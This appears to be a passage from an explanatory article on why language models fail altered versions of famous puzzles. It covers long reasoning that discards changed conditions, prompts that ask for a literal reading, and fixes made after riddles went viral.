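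Some models can answer with or without long reasoning, which allows a cleaner comparison. Jang and colleagues gave four such models 80 altered puzzles, based on ten well-known ones, and ran each puzzle 16 times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Long reasoning off | Long reasoning on | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | −30.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | −26.6 |
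| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | −20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | −0.3 |

Three of the four models did much worse with long reasoning switched on. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so the comparison is between short and long explanations. Each model solved many of the same puzzles when it reasoned less, so an inability to solve them can't explain the drop.

The written-out reasoning suggests how this happens. In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population follows the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. Jang and colleagues made the first pair "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. With reasoning off, the model answered correctly. With reasoning on, it rejected the literal reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. When a puzzle included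 a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the well-known game with discs and pegs), the model treated that statement as a typo.

Jang and colleagues call this second pattern "input distrust". They found reasoning models suggesting that the asker had made a typing error, mistranslation or other slip, and discarding conditions on those grounds. This is the most direct evidence for the slip-repair account, because the model writes the repair down before it answers. The written reason may still not be the cause, because a model that favoured the famous solution for another reason would also have to explain the condition that doesn't fit.

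To find out whether the models had understood the changed condition, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to check the first 15 paragraphs of each reply for steps that matched the correct solution. By this measure, Qwen3-32B understood the condition in 96 per cent of replies with long reasoning and 84 per cent without. Among the replies that passed this check, however, 38 per cent of those with long reasoning were right, compared with 74 per cent of those without. This suggests the model read the condition and then abandoned it. But a long reply that tries many ideas is more likely to contain a matching step, so the measure may overstate understanding in replies with long reasoning.

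A second measure follows the drift back to the original puzzle. The researchers turned each paragraph of the reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the solutions to the original and the altered problem:

contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution / all paragraphs

Accuracy changed little up to a ratio of about 0.4 (12 of 30 paragraphs closer to the original solution, for example) and fell sharply above it. In wrong replies, later paragraphs were more contaminated than earlier ones. This describes the drift well but doesn't show that it causes the error, since a reply that ends with the original answer will resemble the original solution more as it approaches that answer.

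Shortening a model's reasoning can help it with altered problems, but it is not a general remedy. When the researchers cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens and made the model answer, its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 30 to 51 per cent, but its score on the original problems fell from 73 to 29 per cent. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, it scored 36 per cent on the altered problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, which lets users choose how much effort the model spends, did slightly better on the altered problems with medium or high effort than with low.

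The mathematics scores also need caution because two of the six sample problems printed in the paper have the wrong answer in the key. One is to solve (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key accepts x = 3 and x = −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. The other is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive. The key gives 1/36, but (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6)/(7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84. A model that reasoned correctly would lose the mark on both. The puzzles have obvious answers, so their keys are less likely to be wrong, and the largest drops occurred on them.

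The two studies can both be right. Long reasoning gives a model more chances to take a changed detail into account, but also to dismiss it. Companies also train their models to reason in different ways. Malek and colleagues' results were similarly mixed. On trivial versions of famous puzzles, o3 did much better than GPT-4o, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did worse than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reasoning is probably less likely to go off course on the feathers riddle than on most of these puzzles, since a model that writes down both weights only has to compare them.

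### Prompts that ask for a literal reading

A prompt is the easiest thing to change, and the model stays exactly the same. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote one with three stages. It tells the model to read the problem twice and list what is given, then to solve it step by step, and finally to check the answer against the question. It also forbids memorised solutions, unstated assumptions and "standard" interpretations that the problem doesn't mention. The five openly available models all improved on the 149 variants:

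| Model | Usual prompt (%) | New prompt (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 49.7 | 56.4 | 6.7 |
| Phi | 32.2 | 38.3 | 6.1 |
| Llama | 30.9 | 35.6 | 4.7 |
| InternLM | 26.8 | 36.9 | 10.1 |
| Mistral | 22.1 | 27.5 | 5.4 |

These gains amount to 7 to 15 more puzzles solved per model. This suggests that the models were already able to solve those additional puzzles, unless the prompt itself made them easier. The gains may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers repeatedly revised the prompt after looking at failures on benchmark problems. If those problems included the variants, the prompt was partly fitted to the test. Most of the errors remained even with the prompt. An instruction not to use memorised solutions can only help if the model recognises that it is using one.

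Jang and colleagues tried a narrower hint, inserting into Qwen3-32B's reply a statement that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model had to follow the instructions as given. The best of three wordings raised the model's score on the altered AIME problems from 30 to 43 per cent and left its score on the originals about the same. On altered problems from another collection, MATH500, the score rose from 31 to 41 per cent. Each time, the hint closed about a fifth of the gap between original and altered problems. Yan and colleagues' assurance that their puzzles were correct closed about a tenth. Some of the errors may come from models correcting what they take to be slips in the question, but if all of them did, these statements should have raised scores far more.

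The largest reported gains come from a much longer prompt. In *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP*, Lingo, Arroyo and Chhajer describe a prompt that tells the model to interpret every statement literally, quote each object and number from the question, look for a detail that makes the answer obvious, and pick the quickest solution. They tested it on Williams and Huckle's questions. GPT-4o's average score rose from 47 to 79 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's from 31 to 65. On the puzzles in the set, GPT-4o rose from 13 to 58 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 13 to 70. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview had less room to improve, and rose from 77 to 80 per cent overall.

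In one of those puzzles, the task is to measure four gallons with jugs that hold three, five and four gallons. The famous version has no four-gallon jug and needs a series of pours. With the long prompt, a model's answer listed the jugs, identified the one that holds four gallons, and recommended filling it. Listing the objects puts the changed detail into the text that the rest of the answer depends on.

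The question that compares water, bricks, feathers and air is in the popular science category, where GPT-4o scored 100 per cent with and without the prompt. If the classification is unchanged, GPT-4o got this question right without the prompt, so the prompt can't have corrected its answer. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 67 to 100 per cent with the prompt, which would fit one corrected answer out of three, but the average doesn't show which one.

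Besides encouraging literal reading, the prompt asks for an obvious answer and the quickest solution. This hints that the question may be easier than it looks, which helps with a trivial version of a famous puzzle. The prompt can also lower scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 100 to 70 per cent on counting questions and from 63 to 51 per cent on spatial ones, apparently because it followed the instructions too literally. To find out which part of the prompt worked, an experimenter would need to compare it with an equally long one without the hints.

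### Repairs after public attention

A later model may answer a famous altered riddle correctly for reasons that have little to do with any of these factors. Davis's poem *Whack-A-Mole* recounts how, in April 2023, the computer scientist Yejin Choi told GPT that five shirts had dried in the sun in five hours and asked how long thirty would take. GPT answered thirty hours. The correct answer is still five hours, because the shirts dry at the same time.

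In June the model got this question right. Choi then asked how long twenty items would take if five took ten hours, and it answered forty hours. About sixty days later it got that version right too. In a third version, a shirt takes three hours and a pair of trousers five, and the question is how long two shirts take. The model answered six hours. Davis concludes that such systems often learn "only that specific task".

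The story is second-hand, and the poem doesn't mention repeated runs, so luck may have played a part. The pattern still fits a model that learns answers one at a time. It also resembles dataset bias, with the familiar problem being a school exercise instead of a riddle. The wording about shirts is close to that of problems about workers or machines with a fixed rate, where more items usually take proportionally more time.

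A question about a car wash had a similar history in 2026. The user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short way down the street. Chat models often recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. After the question went viral, users found that the models no longer reliably got it wrong. One user changed it to a boat wash 50 metres away, and ChatGPT recommended walking there to have the yacht cleaned. Others objected that this version is ambiguous, because the yacht might already be at the wash. The objection is fair, since a new version can easily change the problem as well as the wording.

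Outsiders usually can't tell whether such a repair reflects a general improvement or only training on the published question and its answer.

Suppose 1,000 copies of the question about a pound of feathers and two pounds of bricks appear on the web, each with the answer that the bricks weigh more. A predictor that links "two pounds of bricks" to "the bricks" will go from zero to 100 per cent on that question without comparing the weights. If it is asked about two pounds of feathers and a pound of bricks, it may still answer "the same", or it may give "the bricks" as a new stock answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the published and unpublished versions of the Alice problem fit this pattern.

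A fair retest needs versions of the riddle that nobody has published. The experimenter would write several altered riddles at the start, varying the weights and which side is heavier, then publish one and keep the others private. If a later model solves them all, it has improved at more than the famous case. If it solves only the published one, the answer was probably in its training text. The experimenter should also switch off web search, since Bing Chat could find a discussion of its own mistake within hours.
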